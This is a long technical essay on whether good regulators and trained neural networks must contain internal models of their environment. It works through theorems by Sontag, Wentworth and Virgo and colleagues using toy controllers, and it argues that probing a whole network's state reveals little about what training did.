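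If the disturbance instead took a random value at each step, a network that implemented the look-up table would still cancel it perfectly. But the network's present state would no longer determine its next one, so it would fail the test. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference in the result must come from the disturbance.

If the principle requires causal autonomy, a network that receives a new observation at every step automatically fails instead of passing, because part of its whole state comes from outside. Exceptions include a network whose only input is an error signal that has settled at zero, and one that runs on its own output. But for a network that constantly receives observations, the input guarantees the result with or without the autonomy requirement, so adding it doesn't make the test more useful.

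The criterion becomes more informative when the input does not identify the state of the environment. Suppose a network's input shows only whether d is low or high. A feedforward network that uses just the present reading has the same problem as the coarse controller. A recurrent network that also stores the previous reading can determine d: low after high means 0, low after low means 1, high after low means 2, and high after high means 3. Its next state then follows from its present one, and it has enough information to hold Z at 0. The two networks differ in the stored reading, which is a proper subsystem. A theorem by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag likewise places the model in a part of the system.

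### Which repairs help

Researchers asking whether capable agents must contain world models have proposed several changes to the principle. One is to relax the autonomy requirement, because real controllers usually keep correcting small errors and often only approach zero error. We could count small errors as zero, but in a chaotic system the neglected differences might grow. For a whole network, this change would only make the criterion easier to satisfy.

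Another proposal is that a change in the world must cause a change in the model. This excludes the two clocks and the rock, but any network with a working sensor passes, because its input changes when the world does. The requirement is also in tension with causal autonomy. The look-up controller responds to every change but cannot run alone, while the original counter can run alone but does not respond to later changes. Only the self-correcting counter does both. A combined test would therefore require a system to carry on correctly without input and to correct itself when input shows that it is wrong.

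Further proposals would extend the theorem to random environments, bad states as well as good ones, and degrees of success. The theorem could also explicitly require the controller's actions to affect the environment, which would disqualify the rock. These changes would bring the principle closer to what agents do, but none would exclude the look-up controller, which copes with random disturbances, recovers from bad states and affects the outcome at every step.

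A more radical version drops the special assumptions about the controller and concerns what an observer could infer about the joint dynamics from the controller. For each joint state, the observer knows the controller's present and next states. In the toy problem, learning that the next controller state is 3 leaves four possible joint states, one for each value of d. If the observer also knows that the system never leaves the matched pairs, only (3, 3) remains. The proposal's author acknowledges that it leaves nothing to prove and works better as a definition. The definition measures how much an observer can learn about the dynamics from the controller, but the result is the same for the look-up controller and the self-correcting counter because they share the same α.

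Thobani's requirement that a model be used has more bearing on whole networks. He allows the user to be a person, so an entire network could count as a model for someone who consults it, as a forecaster consults a weather simulation. But if the model is supposed to explain the network's own success, something in the network has to use it. We then have to distinguish the part that carries the prediction from the part that acts on it, so the model can't be the whole network. Thobani raises a related worry about enactivists, who regard cognition as inseparable from action. He argues that when they say a controller's dynamics, including its actions, instantiate a model of its environment, their notion of a model may be too weak unless they add some other restriction.

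## Theorems that place the model in a part of the system

If something in the system has to use the model, we need to know which part of the system the model is. Two theorems identify that part for different kinds of system. Eduardo Sontag's theorem covers systems that recover from disturbances and places the model in a part whose only input is the error. John Wentworth's theorem covers regulators that must act on information they received earlier and places the model in their memory.

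### A system that adapts

Wonham's theorem assumes that the controller and the plant are already separated. This assumption suits a factory better than a bacterium, because nobody can say in advance which of a bacterium's molecules are the controller. Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* starts with a single undivided system that receives a signal u(t) and has an output y(t), the distance of some quantity from its target. The system adapts to a class of signals if, for every signal in the class and every starting state, its state stays bounded and y(t) tends to zero.

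Sontag's conclusion is that such a system contains a subsystem that can generate every signal in the class. More precisely, there is a change of coordinates that splits the system's state into z₁ and z₂, with

ż₁ = f₁(z₁, z₂) + u g₁(z₁, z₂)

ż₂ = f₂(y, z₂),

where a dot means a rate of change and y depends only on z₁. The internal model is z₂. Its equation doesn't contain u, so the signal can affect it only through y and not directly. When y stays at zero, z₂ runs on its own. For each signal in the class, there is then a starting value of z₂ from which a fixed function φ(z₂) reproduces the signal exactly.

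Sontag considers smooth systems with one input and one output, in which u enters the equations linearly. He makes three further assumptions:

- Recurring signals: the signals come from an environment that follows a fixed rule and keeps returning close to its starting state. Constant signals and sine waves qualify.
- Signal detection: a sudden change in u shows up at once in some derivative of y. Formally, there is a number r such that the rth derivative of y equals b + au, where a and b depend on the system's state and a is never zero. The lower derivatives don't depend on the present value of u.
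- Global coordinates: certain vector fields derived from the system's equations are complete and commute with one another. This ensures that one change of coordinates works for every state.

Linear systems always meet the last condition. Sontag calls it "quite strong" for nonlinear systems in a later version of the paper, *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*. If the condition fails, we may have to accept a model that also receives derivatives of y, or one that exists only near a particular state.

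The central step of the proof uses trajectories on which y is always zero. Each signal in the class has at least one, because the environment keeps returning and y tends to zero. On such a trajectory, all the derivatives of y are also zero, so b + au = 0 and u = −b/a. In the new coordinates, z₁ consists of y and its first few derivatives, so z₁ is zero and a and b depend only on z₂. Therefore u is a function of z₂. Since z₁ always contains at least y, the model is always a proper subsystem.

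The signal-detection condition replaces the robustness that Wonham used to derive the controller's autonomy. Sontag points out that this robustness would require a bacterium to keep adapting even if the chemicals outside were connected directly to its motors, which would be hard to test experimentally. But some extra condition is necessary, because a system whose output is zero for every signal adapts perfectly and need not contain a signal generator.

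The look-up controller in the toy problem produces this kind of output, since it holds Z at 0 whatever the disturbance does. The self-correcting counter lets changes show in Z. If the disturbance skips from 2 to 0, Z becomes 1 for one step before returning to 0. Sontag's theorem is about continuous time, so it doesn't strictly apply to either controller, but its detection condition distinguishes them, while Wonham's conditions do not.

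### Integral feedback against a constant disturbance

Suppose that y is how far a room's temperature is above its target, u is a constant source of unwanted heat and z is the cooling supplied by an air conditioner. In suitable units,

ẏ = u − y − z

ż = y.

The −y in the top line represents heat escaping through the walls. The bottom line is an integrator, so the cooling increases while the room is too warm and decreases while it is too cold.

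If u = 3 and both y and z start at 0, the room warms up, the cooling increases, and after some overshoot the system settles at y = 0 and z = 3. If u then jumps to 5, z settles at 5. This system meets the detection condition with r = 1, because u appears directly in ẏ. The model is z, because while y = 0, z stays constant, as the disturbance does, and equals u.

A controller without memory can't do this. If the cooling were always 9 times the present error (z = 9y), there would be no cooling without an error, and the temperature would settle where u − 10y = 0. With u = 3, that is 0.3 units too warm.

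Sontag also finds an integrator in a published model of *E. coli*, a bacterium that adapts to a constant level of a chemical in its surroundings. The model's two variables are the concentrations of receptors that have bound the chemical and of receptors that haven't. The output y is the difference between the receptors' activity and its usual level. Adding the two equations shows that the total receptor concentration changes at the rate y, so the total is the integrator, although neither concentration is one on its own. The "part" in Sontag's theorem may therefore be a combination of variables that no biologist could isolate physically. The necessary change of coordinates is generally nonlinear (*Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems*, 2010), which can make the part even harder to recognise.

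This freedom can produce an integrator that nobody built. Suppose we remove the thermometer and give the air conditioner a slow sensor that measures the heat source directly. Its reading z follows ż = u − z, and the cooling is again equal to z. Now define w = z − y. Subtracting the room's equation from the sensor's gives

ẇ = (u − z) − (u − y − z) = y,

so w integrates the error, even though no component measures the error. Substituting z = w + y into the room's equation gives ẏ = u − 2y − w, which has the same form as the equation for feedback control.

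In this second design, w combines the sensor's reading with the room's temperature, so the model belongs to the controller and room together. The two designs behave differently when the sensors are disconnected. The slow sensor's reading decays to zero, while an integrator that stops receiving an error keeps its last value. Sontag's theorem guarantees that the whole system contains a model, but we need a further test to find out whether the controller contains it.

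### Wentworth's memory theorem

The setup of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* places the model in the regulator's memory. The regulator receives data X, keeps a memory M of it, and then receives further data Y, which determines its task. It chooses its action using only M and Y. The result depends on the action, the task and the state S of the environment. The regulator can't just copy its input to its output, as it could in Conant and Ashby's setup, because it must decide what to keep before it knows the task.

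By the theorem, if the regulator performs optimally on a sufficiently rich set of tasks and M contains as little information as possible, then M is equivalent to the posterior P(S|X), the probabilities of the environment's possible states given the data.

To see what "sufficiently rich" means, suppose the disturbance d is either 0 or 1, and the controller must choose which value to cancel without seeing d. Before choosing, it gets one of four equally likely readings from a noisy sensor. Readings A and B differ only in whether an indicator lamp flickered, which has nothing to do with d. In one task, cancelling the right value earns 1 point. In the other, it earns 3 points if d is 1 and 1 point if d is 0.

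| Reading X | Probability that d = 1 | Best value to cancel, equal points | Best value to cancel, triple points for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 1 |

With reading C, for example, cancelling 0 earns 0.6 points on average in either task, while cancelling 1 earns 0.4 points in the equal task and 1.2 in the other. A controller that faces only the equal task needs to remember just whether the reading was D, which takes about 0.81 bits. If it may face either task, it must also distinguish C from A and B. Its memory then needs three values, one for each posterior, which take 1.5 bits. Remembering the reading itself would take 2 bits.

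The general proof follows the same pattern. Let M be a fixed function of X, let Y be independent of X and S, and let V(r, s, y) be the payoff from action r in state s and task y. Assume there is always a single best action, though Wentworth says the conclusion holds without this assumption.

1. After reading x, the expected payoff from action r in task y is the sum of P(s|x) V(r, s, y) over all states s. The reading affects this sum only through the posterior, so two readings with the same posterior have the same best action in every task.
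2. The set of tasks is sufficiently rich if, for any two readings with different posteriors, there is at least one task in which their best actions differ.
3. Suppose M has the same value for two such readings. In the task where their best actions differ, the regulator has the same M and the same Y after both readings, so it acts identically and gets one of them wrong. Optimal play therefore requires a different value of M for each posterior.
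4. Suppose instead that M has different values for two readings with the same posterior. By step 1, we can merge these values without changing how well the regulator performs. Merging reduces the entropy of M, so M contained more information than it needed.

Two readings therefore give the same M exactly when they give the same posterior. M can encode the posterior in any one-to-one way, for example by assigning the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the three posteriors in the table.

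The theorem guarantees a model of the environment's state, but not of the rule by which that state changes. If the tasks concern only the present, M need not contain anything about what happens next. If S included the environment's future, an optimal regulator would need to remember whatever helps predict it.

### What minimality contributes

Without the minimality condition, step 4 fails and only half of the conclusion still holds, namely that anyone who knows M can work out the posterior. A memory that stores all of X, including the lamp flicker, satisfies this half.

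If M is a network's whole state, even that half no longer depends on performance. The whole state includes the input, and the posterior is a function of the input, so anyone who knows the right probabilities can calculate the posterior from that state, even if the network is untrained. Steps 1 to 3 are then unnecessary.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, describe how this can mislead an experimenter. Earlier researchers had trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, then frozen it and attached its hidden layer to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which suggested that the hidden layer represented how uncertain the first two were. But Kalburge and Lengyel show that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer merely repeats its inputs, does just as well. They call the mistake the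 "readout fallacy".

Their remedy is to require minimality as well, but only of a particular circuit. They point out that a brain can't meet the requirement if we include its photoreceptors, which preserve the visual input. The same is true of a whole artificial network. Any network that receives enough data passes if we don't require minimality, but adding the requirement makes it fail whenever its input contains anything irrelevant, however well its later layers have compressed the data. We therefore learn little from either version of the test about what training has done inside the network.

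### Cutting the sensor

We can separate what a controller remembers from what it is currently receiving by disconnecting the sensor in the toy problem while the look-up controller and the original counter are running. The sensor's signal is 0 from then on.

The look-up controller's state is now the same whatever d is. The uncertainty about d is 2 bits beforehand and still 2 bits after we inspect the controller:

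I(X;d) = H(d) − H(d|X) = 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

For the counter, c still equals d, so H(d|X) = 0 and I(X;d) is still 2 bits.

| Controller | I(X;d) before the cut | I(X;d) after the cut | Outcome Z after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up, signal falls to 0 | 2 bits | 0 bits | Cycles through all four values |
| Look-up, signal sticks at last reading | 2 bits | 2 bits | Cycles through all four values |
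| Counter | 2 bits | 2 bits | Stays at 0 |

The middle row shows why the experiment must check whether control succeeds, as well as whether the controller's state contains the information. If the signal sticks at its last value, anyone who knows how many steps have passed since the cut can recover d by adding that number to the old reading. The information is still in the controller's state, but control fails because the controller doesn't do the addition.

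Wentworth's theorem is consistent with the look-up controller having no memory. As long as its sensor works, the controller receives the present value of d when it has to act, and nothing it stored earlier could improve its choice, so it needs to remember 0 bits. It would need memory only if it had to use information that it wouldn't receive again.

### Sensing only the outcome

A controller that senses only the outcome receives the same input at every step once its control is perfect, because Z is always 0. A look-up table gives the same action for the same input, but cancelling the disturbance requires actions that cycle through 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the table outputs 1 when d = 3, it outputs 1 again when d has moved to 0, and Z becomes 1. So the controller's internal state has to change even though its input doesn't, and it needs at least four states to produce a cycle of four different actions.

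We can extend this to imperfect control. Let M be what the controller carries over from earlier steps, Z′ the last outcome it sensed and S the present disturbance. As before, assume that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any fixed action. The action R depends only on M and Z′, so

I(M;S) + H(Z′) ≥ I(M,Z′;S) ≥ I(R;S) ≥ H(S) − H(Z).

The leftmost step holds because Z′ can't add more information than its own entropy. Rearranging gives

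I(M;S) ≥ H(S) − H(Z) − H(Z′).

With perfect control, both outcomes have zero entropy, and the memory must carry all 2 bits. If each outcome has half a bit of entropy, the memory must carry at least 1 bit. The controller can't get this information from its input, so this minimum applies to its memory, whereas the earlier one applied to the regulator's actions and its whole state.

Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, give the continuous version for a plant, a controller and an environment with fixed rules. When the controller measures only the error and regulation is perfect, its input is zero, and its equations must still generate the action that keeps the error at zero. The controller has to reproduce that action, which may be less than a full copy of the environment. If a headwind and a gentle slope call for the same extra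 throttle, a car's cruise control needn't distinguish between them.

### Memory in recurrent networks and transformers

In a recurrent network, M corresponds to the hidden state, the activations that pass from one step to the next. X is everything the network has received so far, and Y is what it receives later. The hidden state is a bottleneck because it has a fixed size and the network doesn't receive its earlier inputs again.

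Few trained networks satisfy Sontag's assumptions exactly. Most run in discrete steps, many use activation functions with sharp corners, and training rarely brings an error to exactly zero from every starting state. Wentworth's setup fits trained networks better, but training doesn't guarantee optimal play, and ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for storing more information than it needs. Theorems based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance, relax the requirement of optimal play.

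Kalburge and Lengyel tested small trained networks for both halves of Wentworth's conclusion, though they don't present the experiments as a test of his theorem. They trained one set of probes to recover the correct posterior from a network's hidden activations and another to recover its inputs. If a network stored only the posterior, the probes would recover the posterior well and the inputs badly.

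Some of the networks were feedforward, with 200 hidden units, and estimated one quantity from two groups of 50 simulated neurons. The posterior was easy to recover from their hidden layers, but the inputs were mostly as easy to recover from those layers as from a copycat network. Wentworth's theorem gives no reason to expect a different result, since these networks receive all their data at once and have no later task.

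The task was also not very rich, because the researchers trained the networks to minimise squared error, and the best answer is then the mean of the posterior. Two posteriors with the same mean but different widths have the same best answer. When Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks only on weak responses from the simulated neurons and tested them on stronger ones, the posterior was at first easy to recover. By the end of training, the networks behaved as though they tracked the mean and used a fixed width.

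The recurrent networks are a better test. They had to track a quantity that drifted over 40 steps, using noisy measurements whose reliability varied between trials. The width of the posterior matters here because it determines how much weight to give the next measurement. The best method, a Kalman filter, keeps a running estimate and uses this weighting to update it. With only 13 hidden units, the networks couldn't store the whole sequence.

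The trained networks estimated the quantity accurately and discarded some information about older measurements, but far less than the optimal filter would. The posterior was also harder to recover from them than from a benchmark that kept only the latest 13 measurements. Reducing the hidden layer to 5 units didn't produce a compact posterior either. These networks are small, and a probe measures only what it can learn to extract, but the results are evidence against assuming that good performance and limited memory are enough to make a trained network store the posterior.

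A transformer has a much weaker bottleneck. When it processes a new token, its attention layers can read the stored activations for all earlier tokens in its context, so the natural candidate for M is this whole store, which grows with the text. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) observes that unrestricted look-back gives a transformer no inherent pressure to compress the past into a unified summary, whereas a recurrent network must do so. In this respect the transformer is like the look-up controller with its sensor connected, since the earlier data are still available when it acts.

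*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model's final activations at the last token, from which it predicts what comes next, almost surely identify the entire prompt. These activations therefore don't provide the compact memory we might hope to find in a smaller part of the network. The proof covers standard transformers that generate text from left to right and have smooth activation functions. Two prompts can produce identical activations only for an exceptional set of weights, which random initialisation has zero probability of hitting and ordinary training doesn't reach. Rounding could in principle cause collisions, but the paper reports none in billions of comparisons across six language models.

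So a proper subsystem can be as far from minimal as the whole network. In the example with four readings, such a subsystem would be a memory that always kept the lamp flicker. But its surplus information may be very hard to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that only one source text could have produced the activations at all positions, but that computing this text efficiently is difficult. A fact contributes to mutual information no matter how much work it takes to extract.

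The same problem affects how *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state, a transformer's summary of the past. A belief state there is any function of the text so far that predicts the future as well as the full text does. This requires a sufficient summary but not a minimal one, so the text itself qualifies. The last-token activations of almost any randomly initialised transformer also qualify before training, by the result of Nikolaou and colleagues.

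The paper's training method requires more than its definition does. Alongside the usual objective, a small network learns to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. This encourages the hidden state to work like the memory of a recurrent network, which can be updated without rereading the earlier text. A hidden state that stored the complete transcript could also satisfy this requirement, because adding the next token gives the next transcript. Any compression must therefore come from the limited size of the hidden state and of the small network that predicts it.

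## Attributing beliefs to the whole regulator

Sontag and Wentworth each needed special conditions to find a model in part of a system. Virgo and colleagues instead attribute the model to the whole regulator, and assume little beyond the regulator's success. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment. They wanted a result that also covers the robots and simulated creatures in Artificial Life research that do their tasks with no apparent model, and so look like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's claim. The theorem covers them because it allows the model to be trivial.

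A model here is a set of beliefs that an outside observer attributes to the regulator's states. These beliefs must change as a careful person's would, given the same actions and inputs.

### Good sets and regulating sets

Let x be the state of the regulator and y the state of the environment. At each step the regulator takes an action a that depends only on x. The environment then moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor value s, and the regulator moves to a new state x′:

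a = r(x), (y′, s) = e(y, a), x′ = u(x, s).

Because the regulator acts before it senses, the look-up controller has to hold its latest reading as a state until the next action.

The observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y). The goal can therefore concern the environment, such as a room's temperature, or the regulator itself, such as an animal's body temperature. A regulating set R is a non-empty set of pairs inside G that is forward-closed, meaning that if a pair is in R, the next pair is too. (In earlier sections, R was the regulator's action.) The regulator is good if a regulating set exists.

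For the counter in the toy problem, G and R both consist of the four pairs in which c = d. No smaller R would do, because (2, 2) leads to (3, 3), then to (0, 0), (1, 1) and back to (2, 2).

### From a regulating set to a belief

Given R, the observer attributes to each regulator state x the belief

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

The belief ψ(x) is the set of environment states that can accompany x while the system stays in R, with no probabilities assigned to them. If ψ(x) contains one state, the regulator counts as certain. If it contains every environment state, the regulator counts as completely uncertain. If it is empty, Virgo and colleagues call the belief "absurd", but this causes no problem because x never occurs while the system is in R.

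To count as beliefs, these sets must also change sensibly. Suppose a person knows that the environment's state is somewhere in a set B, takes action a and then receives s. The new state must be in

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}.

The person may also forget something and settle for a larger set. So the belief map ψ is consistent if, for every x and s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

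The coarse controller, which keeps Z at 0 or 1, stores only whether d is low or high, so ψ(low) = {0, 1} and ψ(high) = {2, 3}. If it is in the state "low" and the next reading is also low, a careful person would conclude that d has just moved from 0 to 1. But the controller is in the state "low" again, so the observer must attribute to it the larger belief {0, 1}. The consistency condition allows this forgetting, so the new theorem covers this controller, which Wonham's theorem excluded.

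The main step in the theorem is to prove that ψ is consistent exactly when R is forward-closed:

1. R is forward-closed if, for every pair (x, y) in R, the next pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in R, where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
2. By the definition of ψ, a pair (x, y) is in R exactly when y is in ψ(x). So we can restate the first step: for every x and every y in ψ(x), the new state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)).
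3. Now fix x and s, and collect every y′ that can arise from a y in ψ(x) together with the sensor value s. This collection is update(ψ(x), r(x), s). The second step says that all of it lies in ψ(u(x, s)), which is the consistency condition.

Every step also works in reverse. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in the goal G. R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, which means that the regulator, as interpreted, always believes its goal is met. Saying that the regulator has consistent beliefs according to which it succeeds is therefore another way of saying that it succeeds.

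The proof of consistency doesn't assume that the regulator succeeds. The set of all pairs of regulator and environment states is always forward-closed, and it gives every regulator state the same belief, that the environment could be in any state. So even a regulator that always fails has a consistent belief map. Every good regulator has one that also implies its goal, so this criterion is vacuous for good regulators. Any useful distinction has to come from what the beliefs are like.

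### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop has one internal state. Suppose the wind cycles through four strengths and the door is either open or shut, so the environment has eight states. The doorstop keeps an open door open. G and R then both contain the four states in which the door is open, and the belief attributed to the doorstop is that the door is open and the wind could have any strength.

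We could complicate this belief by adding the temperature of the hinges or the position of everyone in the corridor, perhaps until it covered millions of possibilities. But the doorstop would still have only one state, so the belief would never change and the doorstop would carry 0 bits of information about its environment. Virgo and colleagues say such an interpretation is possible but not necessarily worth taking seriously. For the same reason, they reject the conclusion they find in Conant and Ashby that designers have to start by building a model.

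Their contrasting example is a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only the culprit remains. In a small, exact version, there are four suspects. A and B are tall, C and D are short, and only A and C are left-handed. The detective's state is the list of suspects not yet ruled out, and the detective accuses the last suspect as soon as only one is left. A pair is good unless the detective is accusing an innocent person.

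If the answers are truthful, the culprit always stays on the list, so we can let R contain every pair in which the culprit is listed. The attributed belief is then the list. It starts as {A, B, C, D}, becomes {A, B} if a witness says the culprit was tall, and becomes {A} if a glove turns out to be left-handed. Different evidence would have led to different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, and expect many systems of interest to fall between the detective and the doorstop.

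### Belief maps for the toy controllers

The look-up controller's state x is its latest reading. Its regulating set contains the four pairs in which x = d, so ψ(x) = {x}. The counter has the same belief map, ψ(c) = {c}. Both controllers' beliefs vary with their state, so state-dependence distinguishes them from the doorstop but not from each other.

| Regulator | Attributed belief | Varies with the regulator's state | Next belief depends on which possible input arrives |
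|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | Door open, any wind | No | No |
| Look-up | d is the latest reading | Yes | No |
| Counter | d equals c | Yes | No |
| Coarse | d is in the stored half of the cycle | Yes | Yes |
| Detective | The culprit is on the list | Yes | Yes |

The "No" in the last column is correct even for the look-up controller, which depends on its sensor at every step. A regulator certain that d = 2 can expect only one next reading, 3. If the disturbance skips a value and the reading is 0, no state in ψ(2) could have produced it. The updated set is then empty, and because the empty set is a subset of every set, the consistency condition allows any next belief. The two controllers differ in this case, with the look-up controller moving to {0} and the counter to {3}, and the condition permits both.

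We can still distinguish the two controllers by changing the environment, which the theorem allows because the environment can be one the observer only imagines. If the disturbance cycles through 0, 1 and 3, the look-up controller still has a regulating set, with ψ(2) empty because the reading 2 never occurs. The counter goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (2, 3), which is outside G, so it has no regulating set. If the disturbance follows its original cycle but the sensor always reads 0, the counter succeeds and the look-up controller fails. So the controllers differ in which environments they can regulate, though their belief maps for the original environment are the same.

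Drawing the regulator's boundary differently would also separate the look-up controller from the counter. Virgo and colleagues say that their results would need only small changes if the agent sensed before acting. The look-up controller would then not need to store its reading, so it would have one state, with the constant belief {0, 1, 2, 3}, like a doorstop. The counter would keep its four separate beliefs. The look-up controller's beliefs varied only because its state included the current input.

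Accurate, varying beliefs are not evidence of control either. The stuck controller always outputs 0, but if it stores its latest reading, the pairs in which the reading matches d are still forward-closed, so it has the same belief map as the look-up controller.

### Trivial models under the internal model principle

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* gives another definition of triviality. There, one system models another if a homomorphism maps the modelled system onto the model. The model is trivial if the modelled system consists of the model and a remainder, neither of which affects the other, and the map discards the remainder. The state of such a model gives no information about the remainder.

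After the initial reading, the original counter c and the disturbance d each go up by one regardless of the other. If we allow all sixteen combinations of c and d, the counter is a trivial model of the joint system, and its attributed belief is {0, 1, 2, 3} whatever c is. If we allow only the four matched pairs, the belief narrows to {c}. The counter follows the same rule in both cases, and its belief is informative only because the initial reading made c match d.

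The paper also connects the internal model principle to Bayesian filtering, in which a system repeatedly revises its beliefs about something that changes. Given a homomorphism from the environment to an autonomous controller, we can interpret each controller state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that map to it. The paper proves that these beliefs, which again involve possibilities instead of probabilities, change consistently.

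Unusually, the resulting beliefs never overlap, because each environment state maps to only one controller state. They also ignore observations, because the controller is autonomous. For example, if the controller stores only whether d is even or odd, its beliefs are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. An exact reading of 0 should narrow the next belief to {1}. To keep the beliefs consistent, the interpretation uses a blurred version of the disturbance's rule, in which 0 can lead to either 1 or 3.

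The internal model principle therefore produces beliefs like the counter's. The detective's beliefs overlap and depend on evidence, so they don't fit the principle's definition of a model. The paper concludes that this definition is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

### What the observer contributes

Virgo and colleagues hold that an observer has to decide which system is the regulator, what its goal is and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. The interpretation includes a choice of R, which can matter even when the regulator and goal are fixed.

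Suppose the original counter only needs to keep Z even. It can then either equal d or differ from it by exactly 2, and whichever relation holds at the start continues to hold. This gives three regulating sets: the four pairs that are equal, the four pairs that are 2 apart, and all eight pairs. When c = 2, an observer may therefore attribute to the counter the belief that d is 2, that d is 0, or that d could be either.

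An observer has similar freedom when the beliefs are probabilities. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced this way of mapping a system's states to beliefs, and it requires the beliefs to be probabilities that change by Bayes' rule. One of its examples is a machine that stores only how many more times one of two observations has occurred than the other. If the observations are coin tosses, an observer can interpret the machine as working out which of two biased coins somebody is tossing. Suppose the coins land heads 2/3 and 1/3 of the time and are equally likely at the start. Each head then doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, and after three more heads than tails its probability is 8/9, or about 89%. Another observer may assume that the coins land heads 3/4 and 1/4 of the time, which makes the probability 27/28, or about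 96%. Both interpretations follow Bayes' rule at every step, and nothing in the machine's dynamics favours either.

Virgo and colleagues deny that this makes beliefs arbitrary. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can treat a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us understand it. On their account, the patterns in a system's dynamics that make this interpretation possible are a "real" property of the system. The counter supports their view, because its dynamics determine which interpretations an observer can choose from. When its goal is to keep Z even, anybody can verify that it has exactly three regulating sets and that none of them allows the belief that d = c + 1.

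Those limits can be severe. The 2021 paper proves that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other under every input, its interpretation must assign the same belief to every state. The prior belief and the input together determine the next belief, so every state the machine might move to must be assigned that belief. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of jumping to any of its values would therefore have only trivial interpretations under exact Bayesian updating, despite being an excellent counter. According to the paper, similar conditions should exist for approximate updating. The result doesn't restrict deterministic networks.

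How to measure non-triviality is still an open problem. Virgo and colleagues say much remains to be worked out about it and about how far a system is intertwined with its environment. They suggest scoring an observer's choices numerically, or studying every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once. For living things, the good set might be the states in which the organism still exists.

Requiring beliefs to vary with the state is too weak a test for a whole neural network. If the observer includes the latest input in the network's state, the beliefs can vary only because the input does, as they did for the controller that always output 0. The framework also lacks Thobani's requirement that an agent be able to use a model's predictions, and that controller would fail it. A more demanding test would require beliefs to depend on earlier inputs and to change the network's actions.

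Such a test would also have to specify what the beliefs are about. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish models that predict observations from actions, models that predict an agent's actions from its observations, and models that predict the whole interaction as it unfolds. In one of their examples, the environment has a hidden value of 0 or 1, and the agent sees only noisy readings of it. One action replaces the value with the result of a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. If the value can be left alone for any length of time, predicting the readings requires infinitely many beliefs, because each new reading can shift the probabilities further. But if a controller always resets the value after leaving it alone once or twice, only finitely many beliefs arise. A compact internal state could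 therefore be enough to predict everything that happens under this controller, but not what other actions would lead to. The belief map ψ has a similar limit, because it takes account only of the pairs in R.

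## Why decoding from the whole network proves little

Observers can attribute beliefs to a system without looking inside it, but researchers who study neural networks usually want firmer evidence. They train a probe to predict some property of the world from the network's activations, then measure the probe's accuracy. High accuracy does not by itself show that the network represents the property, because the accuracy may come more from the input or the probe. This risk is greatest when the probe reads the whole network.

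### Information that arrives with the input

Let X be a network's input and W any variable in the world, such as the present disturbance or the sentiment of a review. The weights are fixed and the network adds no noise, so X determines the whole state. Two facts then settle how much the whole state reveals about W:

1. Nothing about W reaches the network except through X, and processing X cannot add information about W. Therefore I(whole state; W) ≤ I(X; W). Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.
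2. The whole state includes X, and anyone who has the whole state can ignore the rest of it. Therefore I(whole state; W) ≥ I(X; W).

Together they give

I(whole state; W) = I(X; W).

The weights do not appear on the right-hand side, so training, which changes only the weights, cannot change this figure. An untrained copy of the network scores the same. The stuck controller was an extreme case, since its whole state carried all 2 bits about d even though it always output 0.

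The earlier inequality gives a minimum for the information that a successful regulator's whole state must carry. The identity gives the exact amount, whether or not the regulator succeeds. Random noise inside the network doesn't change this amount, provided that the noise is unrelated to W and the candidate region still includes the input.

Recurrent networks are a partial exception. Their state at any moment includes the current input but not earlier ones, so it may carry less information than all the inputs so far. How much less depends on what the network has kept, which is why examining memory was informative in Wentworth's setup. A transformer receives the whole text as input, so the identity applies directly.

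Mutual information also does not account for what someone would need to know to use the input. In this technical sense, the word "Paris" carries complete information about the latitude of Paris, because the name identifies the city and the city has only one latitude. If W is the latitude of whichever city the input names, an untrained network therefore carries as much information about W as a network trained on every atlas.

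Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a closely related argument about BERT, an early language model. BERT turns each word of a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The argument concerns the embeddings without the original sentence, so it needs an extra assumption, that BERT never produces the same embedding twice for different words or contexts. Some function BERT⁻¹ can then recover the sentence S from its embeddings. For any linguistic property T,

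I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal, and the embeddings contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT's representations. For a whole network, the equality holds without their assumption, because the network includes the sentence. For many modern language models, Nikolaou and colleagues' result about recovering prompts extends the equality to the activations at a single token.

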